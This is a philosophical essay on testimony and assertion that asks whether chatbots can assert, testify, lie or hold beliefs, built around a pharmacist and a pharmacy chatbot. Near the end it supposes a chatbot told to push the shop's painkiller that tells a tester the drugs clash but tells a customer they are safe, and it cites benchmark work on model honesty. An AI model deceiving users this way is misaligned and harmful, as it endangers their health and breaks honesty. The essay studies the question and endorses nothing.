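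People can make a claim without giving their word for it. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone corrects a friend about the history of a paradox but adds "don't take my word for it" and names an ancient book to check. She still asserts the claim, but she has withdrawn the invitation to trust her. If she had said, "Wait, no, I may be confusing it with something else," she would have withdrawn the assertion too. In another example, Stephen and Anna are going home from her parents' house. He wants her to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that telling her so will start a row, so he muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. If this works, Anna learns what he thinks, but she doesn't gain the special right to make him justify it that telling her would have given her.

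One of the main arguments for the assurance view is that hearers have the right to refer challenges back to the speaker. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* gives an example in which your friend Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If someone else challenges you about this, you can say that Frost told you and leave him to defend the claim, instead of searching the catalogue yourself. If he has no good grounds for it, the challenger can criticise him as well as you. Supporters of the view say that people who draw a conclusion from evidence, by contrast, have to defend it themselves.

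But this right has limits. In *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) imagine that Betsy tells Irene about a short cut. Irene passes it on to Dean, who is driving, and they get lost. "But Betsy told me" is a poor defence if Dean knows nothing about Betsy. "Betsy has always given me good directions" is a much better one. Maitra and Nolan take this as an objection to the assurance view, since on that view Betsy had taken on some of the responsibility. But Betsy and Irene can both be at fault, Betsy for giving bad directions and Irene for believing someone she had no reason to trust.

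### Guarantees from unreliable people

Moran compares assuring someone with promising, but Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, thinks the comparison gives Moran's view little support. If a neighbour promises to weed your garden without thinking about whether he has time, he is still bound by the promise, and you have a good reason to rely on it. But if he assures you that it rained in Portland without knowing whether it did, he has given you no good reason to believe him. A speaker may also give you a better reason to believe him by sounding more certain, whereas a promise is equally binding whether it is lukewarm or emphatic.

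This leads to the main objection from people who hold the evidential view, which is that a speaker's guarantee seems either useless or superfluous. Suppose Dean assures Irene that a certain tree is a scribbly gum. If she has ample evidence that he knows nothing about trees, Maitra and Nolan argue, she can't come to know what the tree is by accepting his guarantee. If she has evidence that he is an expert, he can simply say what it is, and her evidence of his expertise is enough for her to know it without a guarantee.

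Moran answers that having a reason is different from having a good one. As Schmitt explains it, a speaker gives the hearer some reason to believe him just by giving his word. Whether it is a good reason depends on facts he can't create by speaking, such as whether he is sincere and has taken proper care over his own belief. Moran adds that these facts have no bearing on the speaker's words until he uses them to assert something. Suppose an excellent pharmacist is rehearsing a play in which his character says that two medicines are safe together. His training gives nobody a reason to believe the line, because he isn't vouching for it.

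This is right about the play, but it does little to support the assurance view. People who reject that view can agree that the pharmacist's training counts only when he means what he says, and still hold that he only has to assert something, without also giving his word. The customer wants to know whether the answer is likely to be right, and the pharmacist's training bears on that much more directly than his willingness to answer for it.

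Nickel, drawing on Hinchman's later work, describes a case in which an assurance seems to add something. Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible, and a machine that reads Serena's thoughts correctly shows him that she thinks they are. But Serena's standards may be lower than Henrik's, especially if he has just had food poisoning. If she knows this and tells him that the leftovers are edible, she is fitting her answer to his needs. Similarly, a pharmacist may believe that a painkiller is safe, meaning safe for most people, but when he tells a woman on a blood thinner that it is safe, he has to mean safe for her. An evidentialist can accept all this and still say that a speaker who considers the hearer's needs provides better evidence.

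An assurance can also be worthless even when the speaker has excellent credentials. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and a dean at his university, was found in 2011 to have based much of his research on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him. Nickel objects that supporters of the assurance view seem committed to endorsing this kind of trust. He thinks that in science, where the standards are high, people should make substantial checks of their own.

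Graham rejects Moran's argument about the cigarette butt too, because whether deliberate evidence is misleading depends on why someone produced it. Hikers pile up stones to mark a safe path, and other walkers don't trust the stones less when they realise someone put them there on purpose. Graham also points out that there is often no better evidence of what a person believes than what they say. For example, nobody could work out Moran's views on testimony just by watching him.

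### Staking a reputation

Maitra and Nolan offer a rival explanation, which they call the staking view. A person who tells others something risks his reputation for telling the truth, because they will be less likely to believe him next time if he turns out to be wrong. This gives him an incentive to get things right, so his choice to speak is some evidence that what he said is true. Maitra and Nolan compare this to learning that Dean has bet money on rain tomorrow. The more Dean stands to lose, the better the evidence that it will rain, and you can see this without trusting him.

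Invented numbers can show how this works. Suppose the customer initially thinks the two medicines are as likely to be safe together as not. If they are safe, there is a 90% chance that the pharmacist will say so. If they are not, and he has a reputation to protect, there is only a 10% chance that he will say they are safe. When he does say it, the probability that they are safe rises to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 90\%.$$

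If he had nothing to lose, he might be careless enough to call an unsafe pair safe 45% of the time. The same words would then raise the probability that the pair is safe to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or about 67%.

This explains why people believe friends more readily than passers-by, since a friend has to live with the consequences of being wrong, and why they are warier of anonymous sources, who risk very little. Someone who says "trust me on this" is staking more of his reputation on being right. Statements made at gunpoint are poor evidence because a frightened speaker isn't choosing his words to protect his reputation.

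The staking view also deals easily with people who overhear. In one example, Dean tells Irene that redback spiders are common in the area while Aaron, whom Dean dislikes, eavesdrops. Aaron seems to have as good a reason to watch out for spiders as Irene does. Maitra and Nolan think Hinchman can't explain this, because Dean invited only Irene to trust him. But Moran, on Graham's reading, thinks Aaron has the same reason as Irene to believe Dean and lacks only her right to complain. Graham compares this to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce but which other drivers can also rely on most people to obey.

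Graham suggests that Moran's hearer must be reasoning that the speaker would not have risked complaint without good grounds. The speaker's willingness to take that risk is then evidence, of much the same sort as a bet. On this reading, Moran is closer to Maitra and Nolan than he first appears. The evidential view therefore seems to explain better why it is reasonable to believe people.

The staking view is worse at explaining what speakers owe. Suppose the pharmacist is retiring this afternoon and moving abroad, so his reputation no longer matters to him. On the staking view, the customer now has less reason to believe him, but he still owes her just as much care. If, without checking, he tells her that the medicines are safe to take together, he wrongs her as much as he would have yesterday. The assurance view explains why: she asked him, he gave her his word, and she relied on it.

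### Letting people down and refusing to believe them

A hearer can have a complaint even if the speaker was sincere. The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote in 1946 that a speaker who says "I know" lightly may be responsible for getting the hearer into trouble. Moran helps to explain this by distinguishing two kinds of sincerity. A speaker can be sincere in believing what he says, and he can also be sincere in having the good grounds he presents himself as having. The pharmacist who answers from memory is sincere in the first way but perhaps not in the second, so the customer can complain that he spoke as if he knew.

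A man behind her in the queue overhears the answer and takes the same two medicines. The same carelessness hurts him, but he is in a weaker position because the pharmacist wasn't speaking to him and knew nothing about his health. Philosophers disagree about whether people who overhear can demand reasons from the speaker. Nickel cites experiments by John Turri suggesting that people ordinarily don't think so. Nickel adds that this may have more to do with privacy than with knowledge, because it is rude to interrogate someone about a conversation you weren't part of.

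Speakers can also have a complaint when they aren't believed. Anscombe wrote, "It is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed." *Testimonial insult and moral reasons* (2018) gives an everyday example. You tell a woman something about your work. She knows that you are good at your job and don't make things up, but she tells you that she doesn't believe you, because she thinks you are trying to look better than you are. Hazlett (2017) quotes Austin's similar remark that refusing to accept someone's "I know" insults them "in a special way". One explanation is that people who tell you something take their own credibility for granted, and you openly question it when you refuse to believe them.

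Refusing to take someone's word doesn't always insult them. Suppose a woman tells you it is noon, but you have seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post without noticing. Hinchman says she has no right to feel slighted if you doubt the watch, because you aren't doubting her. *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier* (2016) similarly argues that whether a refusal insults the speaker depends on the hearer's reasons, such as thinking she is incompetent or insincere. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stranger gives you directions and then sees you ask someone else. He would probably be offended. But a customer who asks a second pharmacist about a blood thinner has a good excuse, because even a very reliable pharmacist sometimes makes mistakes, and a mistake about this drug could kill her.

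Refusing to take someone's word can be much worse than a slight. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. Her main example is from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for a rape he did not commit. He tells the truth, and the evidence supports him, but the white jurors can't bring themselves to take his word over a white woman's. Fricker thinks that, besides wrongly convicting him, they wrong him as someone who knows things and can tell them to others. An innocent mistake about how far to trust someone is not an injustice of this kind.

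A speaker can reasonably ask for a fair hearing, but he can't demand that anyone believe him when the evidence is against him. Fricker asks hearers to notice where prejudice has lowered their opinion of a speaker and to raise it to compensate. A juror who did this would be following the evidence more closely.

### Correcting an honest mistake

Suppose the sincere pharmacist looks up the combination an hour after the customer has left and finds that he was wrong. He was honest when he spoke, but she is at home with both packets and still believes him. Most people would say he has to call her, but it is less obvious that honesty requires it.

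Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) examine the question in *Honest but Wrong* by adding a second point in time to their program for judging what people say. In their example, a client asks a legal assistant how long she has to appeal a decision. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and says 30 days, but the limit is 15. Later the assistant learns the current rule.

Icard and colleagues prove that the assistant can never violate a duty of honesty by keeping quiet if that duty applies only at the moment of speaking. The program judges each statement by what the speaker believed when making it, so the original answer still counts as honest. After learning the rule, the assistant can honestly say that the 30-day limit is wrong, but it can also say nothing without making a dishonest statement. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids a speaker to let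 someone go on believing a statement that the speaker made but no longer believes.

They compare this with a rule that looks only at consequences and counts a missed deadline as −3. While there is still time to appeal, silence leads to −3 and a correction to 0, so this rule requires the assistant to correct the mistake. If the assistant discovers the mistake only after the deadline has passed, the total is −3 either way, so the rule permits silence, but the persistent duty still requires a correction.

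The proof is sound but not very surprising, since it follows almost directly from judging each statement by what the speaker believed at the time. Much more depends on the added duty, for which Icard and colleagues give little argument. They mention precedents, including an American Bar Association rule that lawyers must correct false statements of law or material fact they have made to a court.

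The assurance view can supply a justification. The pharmacist took responsibility for the truth of his answer, and the customer still relies on it after she leaves the shop. If she had challenged him at the counter and he had realised his mistake, he would have had to withdraw his answer, and her going home does not seem to release him from that duty. Concern for his reputation is a less dependable reason to call her, because calling means admitting the mistake, and he may prefer to keep quiet if nobody is likely to trace the bleeding to him.

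The late correction is also more useful in real life than in the program, where it could only prevent the missed deadline. A client who learns why she missed the deadline might ask the court for more time or seek compensation. If the pharmacist's customer is already in hospital, her doctors may need to know what she took. So a rule about consequences will often require late corrections too. The two approaches differ only when the truth would do the hearer no good. Even then, she may feel that the speaker owes her an explanation.

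The persistent duty needs some refinement. A pharmacist who never checks his old advice never stops believing it, so he never has to correct it. Icard and colleagues leave the duty to find things out for later work. They also allow no exceptions, so a man who gave a passer-by the wrong closing time for a museum would have to track her down if he thought she still believed it. A more sensible duty would depend on how much the hearer stands to lose and how hard she would be to reach. The program also can't represent someone who merely becomes unsure, although "I'm not certain any more, so please don't take them until I've checked" may be what the customer needs to hear.

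### The same answer from an instrument

Now suppose the pharmacy has a device on the counter. Customers scan two packets, and a green light comes on if the medicines are safe together. The device is right exactly as often as the pharmacist, and the customer knows this. She scans two medicines that are in fact safe together, sees the green light and takes them. She has the same true belief the pharmacist would have given her, and equally good evidence for it.

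But she hasn't taken anyone's word. If her husband asks how she knows, she can mention the green light, but she has to defend the answer herself by explaining why she relied on the light, perhaps citing the device's record. If she doubts the light and asks the pharmacist as well, she isn't slighting anyone. If the light is wrong, she may be disappointed in the device, as she might be in a bridge that gave way, but it hasn't betrayed her. And the device has no duty to tell her if new research shows that an earlier green light was a mistake.

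Fricker uses a distinction of Edward Craig's that fits this case. An informant tells people things, while a source of information is anything they can learn from. When the customer describes her back pain to the pharmacist, she is his informant. When he notices bruises on her arms and suspects that she takes a blood thinner, she is only a source of information. Fricker thinks that part of what is wrong with testimonial injustice is that the hearer treats a person as no more than a source of information. Nobody wrongs the device by treating it that way. (Whether a chatbot can be an informant is a further dispute.)

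A customer who needs only a true answer loses nothing by getting it from the device. If the answer is wrong, she can't hold the device responsible, but she may be able to hold responsible someone who vouched for it. The pharmacist may have told her that she could rely on the light, or the manufacturer may have told him so.

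## Can a machine assert or testify?

The chatbot on the pharmacy's website replied in a sentence, like the pharmacist, and will produce reasons if the customer asks for them, but like the device with the green light, it answered without anyone at the pharmacy knowing that she had asked. Some philosophers conclude that a chatbot is only an instrument. Others think it speaks for the people who run it, or that its answers are a new kind of testimony. So they disagree about who, if anyone, told the customer that her two medicines were safe together.

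### An instrument that produces sentences

Edward Craig distinguishes informants from sources of information. Producing sentences isn't enough to make something an informant, though a chatbot may seem to be one because it answers questions. Elizabeth Fricker (not the Miranda Fricker who wrote about testimonial injustice) calls automatic train announcements "fake testimony" because they only sound like a person making statements. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that she also thinks a passenger who finds out that the voice is automatic has no less reason to believe it. He was relying on the station's system to be right, and he still can.

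Sanford Goldberg has given the best-known argument for treating computers as instruments rather than testifiers. He separates beliefs based on testimony from "instrument-based" beliefs, which people form by relying on a device. In his view, a testifier must be someone others can assess as rational and responsible. If a computer gives out false information, he says, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself".

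This fits much of how people treat chatbots. As with the green light, the customer doesn't insult anyone by checking the chatbot's answer with a pharmacist, and if the answer is wrong, it makes sense to have someone fix the chatbot. It also implies that she should look for a good record on questions like hers before she relies on the chatbot.

Freiman objects that philosophers discuss instruments in terms of signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces statements in ordinary language. The customer has to know what a green light stands for, but she can understand "Yes, you can take both" without learning a code. This difference doesn't seem very deep, since a thermometer that displayed "It is 20 degrees in here" instead of "20" would still be a thermometer.

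A bigger difference is that an instrument usually measures one thing. The manufacturer of the green-light device can test it on every pair of medicines it covers, and the same two packets should always give the same result. A chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question, and a good record on painkillers doesn't show that it is reliable on children's doses. If it is an instrument, nobody has calibrated it for most of the questions people ask it. That is a reason to rely on it less, but it doesn't make the chatbot a testifier.

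Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks using a chatbot feels so much like a conversation because people are playing a game of make-believe, in which the outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Make-believe can still teach people things. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy is pretending that the country is a boot, and you learn where the town is. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. Chatbots can usually defend what they have said, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and withdraw it when someone shows that it has no support. Philosophers like Robert Brandom expect exactly these things of someone who makes an assertion.

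If the instrument view is right, the wrong answer about the painkiller was a faulty reading, and nobody asserted it. Someone may still have asserted that the chatbot was reliable.

### Speaking for someone else

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel discussed earlier systems that put together messages to suit a new context. He argued that they can author original messages and even simulate what a speaker does in meaning something. But he thought that ultimate responsibility for their speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says there.

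This is close to proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through words that another party or a device produces. Manufacturers do it with leaflets, and railways with recorded warnings. If chatbots work the same way, the customer has someone to complain to, and nobody has to settle whether the chatbot has beliefs.

One of Williams and Bayne's two objections is that the father knows what he wants his daughter to ask for, but when someone questions a chatbot, nobody has the answer in mind before it appears. They allow that some cases are easier. For example, a police department might use an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorse every fine the system issues. They think such cases are of limited interest because most of the debate is about general-purpose chatbots, which don't speak for any organisation in this way.

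The pharmacy is more like the police department, because its name is on the page and it invites customers to ask about medicines. But it can't be endorsing everything the chatbot produces. If a prankster gets the chatbot to say that bleach cures headaches, nobody could honestly report that the pharmacy recommends bleach. More plausibly, the pharmacy endorses answers to the kinds of ordinary questions it invites, which clearly include the one about the painkiller.

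*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) raises the second objection. A proxy who reads from a script is only a channel for someone else's assertion. But a press officer who has to work out what her employer would say makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can criticise her if she gets this wrong. Williams and Bayne think a chatbot does too much to be only a channel. But if it is more like the press officer, it needs whatever mental abilities she needs, and the proxy theory no longer avoids the hard question of whether it has them.

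That is a problem for anyone who wants to show that the chatbot itself asserts things, but it matters less to whether the pharmacy did. Suppose a pharmacist has a drawer of answer cards from a contractor and tells customers, "Take the card for your medicines. It will tell you whether they're safe together." He has never read the cards. A customer who takes one and comes to harm can reasonably say that the pharmacy told her the medicines were safe. Her complaint would be the same if the contractor had used software to write the cards. The chatbot differs from the cards in one more way, because it writes its answer when the customer asks.

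Even if the pharmacist asserted only that the cards were reliable, the customer can challenge that claim too, and the pharmacist can't defend it if he never checked the cards.

Many chatbots come with a notice that they can make mistakes. Like "don't take my word for it" in Hinchman's example, such a notice withdraws the invitation to trust without clearly withdrawing the claim. A pharmacy that advertises its chatbot as a source of advice, but adds this notice underneath in small type, both invites trust and declines it.

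Sometimes the user makes the assertion. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that a model's output can convey the intentions of the people who design it, deploy it or give it instructions. If the customer asks the chatbot to draft an email telling her doctor that she has stopped taking the blood thinner, and she sends it, she is the one making that assertion.

### A kind of testimony of its own

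In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) question why the source of an announcement should matter so much. An employee who makes an announcement over an airport loudspeaker has asserted something. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, it serves the same function, sounds the same to passengers, and informs them in the same way. Freiman and Miller therefore think it should count as a kind of assertion, which they call "quasi-testimony". To qualify, the machine's designers must have built it to produce output that people perceive as very similar to testimony, and the output must meet a standard similar to one that testimony has to meet.

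They list several differences between people and machines, including that machine assertion isn't playful and follows a script for a particular context. Language models have since made both differences much smaller. They can produce jokes, and they can answer questions about blood thinners and train times in the same conversation.

The loudspeaker example supports the proxy view at least as well as it supports the idea that machines testify. The employee is probably reading out a message that the airport wrote. If so, the airport makes the assertion whether she or a computer reads it, which is why it doesn't matter to passengers which one they hear.

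Freiman later proposed a separate concept for chatbots, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The hearer experiences it much as she would experience the same testimony from a person.

A defibrillator that plays a recording telling rescuers to attach the pads fails the second condition, and so does a phone that reads out a text message from your brother. Helen, a virtual assistant that answers questions about Covid-19, meets the condition because it could report that health workers had given 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses by 21 June 2021, a sentence that no human had thought of or decided to send to anyone.

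The pharmacy chatbot's answer seems to meet all three conditions, so on Freiman's view the customer received false AI-testimony. Freiman agrees that a chatbot has no intentions and that nobody can hold it responsible. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind the chatbot. Because there may be many of them, Freiman leaves how to divide it for later work.

The concept has some odd features. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the statement is true, even if the chatbot is unreliable. A lucky guess would apparently give the customer knowledge. The third condition also depends on appearances. Freiman mentions that some chatbots display their answers slowly, as if someone were typing them, which may make an answer feel more like testimony. But this doesn't affect whether the answer is right or who should be held responsible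 for it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a more thorough revision in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They suspect that theories of assertion are too closely tied to how humans happen to communicate, and that philosophers could find a more abstract notion that also fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to work out this theory and show that it is better than existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever don't attempt. Weng Hong also defends AI testimony in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), but considers the halfway category of quasi-testimony unnecessary.

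### Does a speaker need something to lose?

According to Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function and those it deals with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its purpose is to match the facts, as a thermometer's display is meant to. The outputs of a language model that has had only its first stage of training don't meet this requirement, because that training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Butlin and Viebahn allow that further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to what reliable sources support), may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. Whether the pharmacy chatbot's outputs have one depends on whether its developer mostly rewarded correct answers or pleasing ones.

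The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. Williams and Bayne give three conditions for a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense: hearers must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable different chatbots are, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. For that, a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

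They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After a certain number of presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its errors and it responds, but it would be strange to say that they sanction it or that it makes assertions.

Responses to a chatbot's mistakes can look like sanctions. The customer might tell the chatbot it was wrong, and it might apologise and give a different answer. But her correction is just part of the text the model is continuing, and in a basic system the next customer's conversation starts without it. Retraining lasts longer, but it resembles what happens to the thermometer. The pharmacy could also withdraw the chatbot from its website. This might be expensive for the pharmacy and embarrassing for the developer, but it's hard to see how it would harm the model, which may still be answering questions on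 other companies' websites.

Butlin and Viebahn therefore need to require that a sanction be bad for whoever receives it, or the thermometer would pass their test. The requirement also makes sense, because not everything that improves advice is a sanction. A fine and a refresher course might both improve a pharmacist's advice, but the fine works only because he would rather keep his money. Retraining an AI system is more like the course, since it does not depend on the system wanting to avoid it.

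The condition doesn't affect how much the customer can learn from the answer. On the staking view, a pharmacist's word is better evidence because he has a reputation to lose. But if a developer trains a chatbot to be just as accurate, its answer is as good as his, even though the chatbot has nothing at stake. The pharmacist differs from the chatbot in that his interests allow criticism to matter to him.

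Young children are a difficulty for this test. Williams and Bayne describe a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She can learn from correction, but losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They compare her to a child who takes a few hesitant steps but isn't quite a walker yet. They call such children "proto-asserters", because they have only some of the features of an asserter or have them only partly, and they put chatbots in the same category. On this view, meeting two of the three conditions for sanctions counts in a chatbot's favour. They deny that the thermometer is a serious rival, because it can't explain its readings or switch between stating something and asking a question.

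This is a sensible way to describe abilities that come in degrees, but it is less helpful for resolving a complaint. If the chatbot only partly asserted that the medicines were safe, it isn't clear what the customer may demand from it, or whether its part reduces what she may demand from the pharmacy.

Companies are another hard case, because they aren't conscious but make assertions in leaflets and advertisements. The fact that people with something to lose stand behind a company explains this better than the idea that the company itself cares about its reputation, in the sense that its procedures respond to falling sales. In that sense, a chatbot whose settings respond to falling ratings would also care, and so would the thermometer. People with something to lose also stand behind the pharmacy's chatbot, so the test gives a reason to look for the speaker among them.

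Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes a stricter view of what a sanction involves. He thinks that being open to sanction means holding a position in a human practice, and that a machine can't get any closer to that position by behaving better. Similarly, someone might know the law better than any judge and still have no power to sentence anybody. Fenoglio therefore thinks only people can be accountable for what a chatbot produces, although he leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. Leighton similarly distinguishes responding to rules, which models do when they adjust to a correction, from owning a claim as something one can be held to. Unlike Fenoglio, he thinks responding to rules is enough for taking part in language, though not for being responsible.

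*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Habermas thinks that speakers implicitly claim to be saying something true, to be right to say it and to be sincere. Monti argues that a chatbot can't back up these claims, because it has no experience of the world, no social relationships with other speakers and no inner states to be sincere about. The argument is weaker for truth than for sincerity. If the pharmacy's chatbot uses a database of drug interactions, it can at least show the customer the entry its answer came from. Monti accepts that better explanations would narrow the gap, but doesn't accept that they would close it.

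### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, has a different reason for excluding present models. He starts from Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity, and adds that people who cooperate in it show each other "discursive respect". This is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. If the customer wants to know whether a painkiller is safe for her, a pharmacist with discursive respect tries to get the answer right for her. The argument has six steps:

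1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. To be able to do that, a speaker must be able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

The argument doesn't imply that liars make no assertions. A lying pharmacist could have spoken cooperatively, and he deceives his customer by seeming to.

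The second step is the most disputable. Almotahari supports it by asking what people owe to chatbots. If two people are doing something together and one does his part out of respect for the other, she ought to respect him too, or she is taking advantage of him. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same respect, but we don't owe them any. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while he is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is still producing its answer.

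Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting animals in a video game, even though they know the animals aren't real. That seems plausible, and most people would probably agree with him about the tab.

The second step doesn't follow as clearly. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because they aren't vulnerable in the right way. Ignoring a person can make him feel small, but this can't happen to a present-day model. This explanation is about what others can do to the model, whereas discursive respect is about how a speaker treats the hearer. A system might reliably take account of what the customer wants to know and still be impossible to treat unfairly. She would then owe it nothing in return, but this wouldn't show that it had no discursive respect for her.

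Almotahari would reply that a disposition that creates no duty to reciprocate isn't the kind of respect he means. This reply saves the second step but makes the fifth harder to believe. To learn from what she is told, the customer needs a speaker who tries to get the answer right for her. Almotahari hasn't shown why she also needs one whose feelings she could hurt.

He also argues more directly that models don't care about getting things right, because developers train them to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. But this describes the first stage of training better than it describes later training for correctness.

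The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari uses "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that very young children don't assert in this sense, though they do in the everyday one. He grants that people might learn from a chatbot as they learn from a reliable clock. So someone who believes in quasi-testimony could agree that machines don't assert in his sense, and add that they do something else.

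He replies to the loudspeaker argument that the employee, unlike the computer, cooperates with the passengers. But he makes an exception for an employee performing a mindless task. Some real announcements are probably made this way, and passengers still take them as the airport's word.

### Treating chatbots as if they were testifiers

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes avoiding much of this dispute by treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. It accepts that present systems probably lack the intentions that testimony requires. But it argues that revising the concept of testimony, or inventing new concepts as Freiman does, helps little with practical questions such as which system to rely on.

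Scientists use models in this way. Mary Hesse, the philosopher on whom the thesis draws, discussed how physicists compare gas molecules to billiard balls. The balls move and collide as the molecules do, but they are also coloured, and physicists don't conclude that molecules are coloured too. Similarly, if two chatbots give the customer different answers, she can ask how she would choose between two pharmacists. She might compare their track records and check which one other experts agree with. But she shouldn't assume that either chatbot worries about its reputation, as a pharmacist might.

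This is good advice for deciding what to believe, but it is much less useful for deciding who owes the customer an explanation. A pharmacist would owe her one. That part of the comparison doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because its lack of responsibility is one of the main differences between them.

### Whose answer was it?

Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, thinks philosophers disagree about whether machines can assert things partly because they disagree about what assertion is, and that a machine's output fits some conceptions of assertion better than others. If asserting means producing a sentence whose function is to be true, a chatbot trained for correctness may well assert things. But other conceptions require a speaker who is open to criticism when the assertion is false or unfounded.

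The chatbot loses nothing if it explains its answer badly to the customer. But she can also ask the pharmacy for an explanation. The pharmacy would be absurd to reply that it had never told her anything about painkillers, because it had invited her to ask and given her the answer under its own name. The wrong answer was most plausibly the pharmacy's assertion, even though nobody who worked there had ever thought of it.

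Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they haven't asserted. But people often accept responsibility through what they do, so the pharmacy may be responsible for this particular answer even if it never explicitly agreed to be. A pharmacist who answers questions at the counter all day can't avoid responsibility by saying that he never agreed to it. The prankster's answer about bleach is different, because the pharmacy didn't offer to answer questions like his.

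Whether the developer asserted anything depends on what it said and to whom. If it told the pharmacy that the model was accurate enough for medical questions, it made an assertion to the pharmacy. It told the customer nothing, unless the pharmacy's page also presents the answers as the developer's own.

It would be harder to find a speaker if the customer had asked a general-purpose chatbot on the developer's own website. The developer's name would be on the page, but the developer invites questions about almost anything and may warn that the answers can be wrong, so it is much less natural to say that the developer told her the medicines were safe. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a choice between denying that such machines speak and broadening the notion of responsibility. Here it seems better to say that nobody asserted the answer. She could still ask the developer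 why it offered her a tool that gives wrong answers about blood thinners, just as she could ask the manufacturer of the green-light device about a faulty light.

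## Can a machine lie or be honest?

Suppose the pharmacy has instructed its chatbot to recommend the shop's own painkiller whenever it can. The model tells a tester who asks it a plain question that this painkiller and the blood thinner are dangerous together, but it tells the customer who asks on the website that they are safe.

A person who did this would almost certainly be lying. For the chatbot to be lying, on the traditional definition, it would need something that works like a belief that the medicines clash, an answer that contradicts this belief, and something like an aim to make the customer believe the answer. The answer on her screen is there for anyone to read, but the belief and the aim are in dispute. (Someone who thinks that lying requires assertion, and that chatbots can't assert anything, will say that it can't strictly lie whatever else is true of it.)

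### Does a language model believe anything?

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that present AI systems "can neither lie nor con". A liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it, and a con man has to know who he is and pretend to be someone else. Rehak thinks a language model knows neither the truth nor who it is, because it only uses statistics about its training texts to calculate which word is likely to come next. The meaning of the words can't matter to it, so strictly speaking it doesn't even make mistakes. The companies that run chatbots do have interests and may know the truth, so he thinks complaints should go to them.

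One of Rehak's reasons is that a model's architecture and data dictate its exact output. That isn't enough, since a lying pharmacist's words may also follow from the state of his brain, and we would still call him a liar. Rehak's better argument is that lying requires at least an internal state and a model of the other person's mind. If a chatbot had no internal state that represented the medicines as dangerous together, its answer would have nothing to contradict.

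Researchers can partly check whether models have such states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects several results suggesting that they do. A model trained to continue records of Othello games represented the board internally. Llama 2 models represent times and places in a structured way. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris also uses this fact when the question changes. So training on words can apparently produce states that correspond to the things the words are about.

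Whether these states are beliefs depends on what a belief is. Functionalists define a belief by what it does. On their view, a woman believes that two medicines are unsafe together if, for example, she keeps them apart and warns her friends about them. A machine could have a belief if one of its states played a similar role. Other philosophers think that belief requires consciousness or some direct contact with the world, and experiments on a chatbot's answers are unlikely to change their minds.

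Ren and colleagues define a model's belief functionally, as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to answer differently, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also send a traveller to Paris if he asks the way to the capital. They leave open whether this is belief in the human sense, but they find that larger models pass their consistency checks more often.

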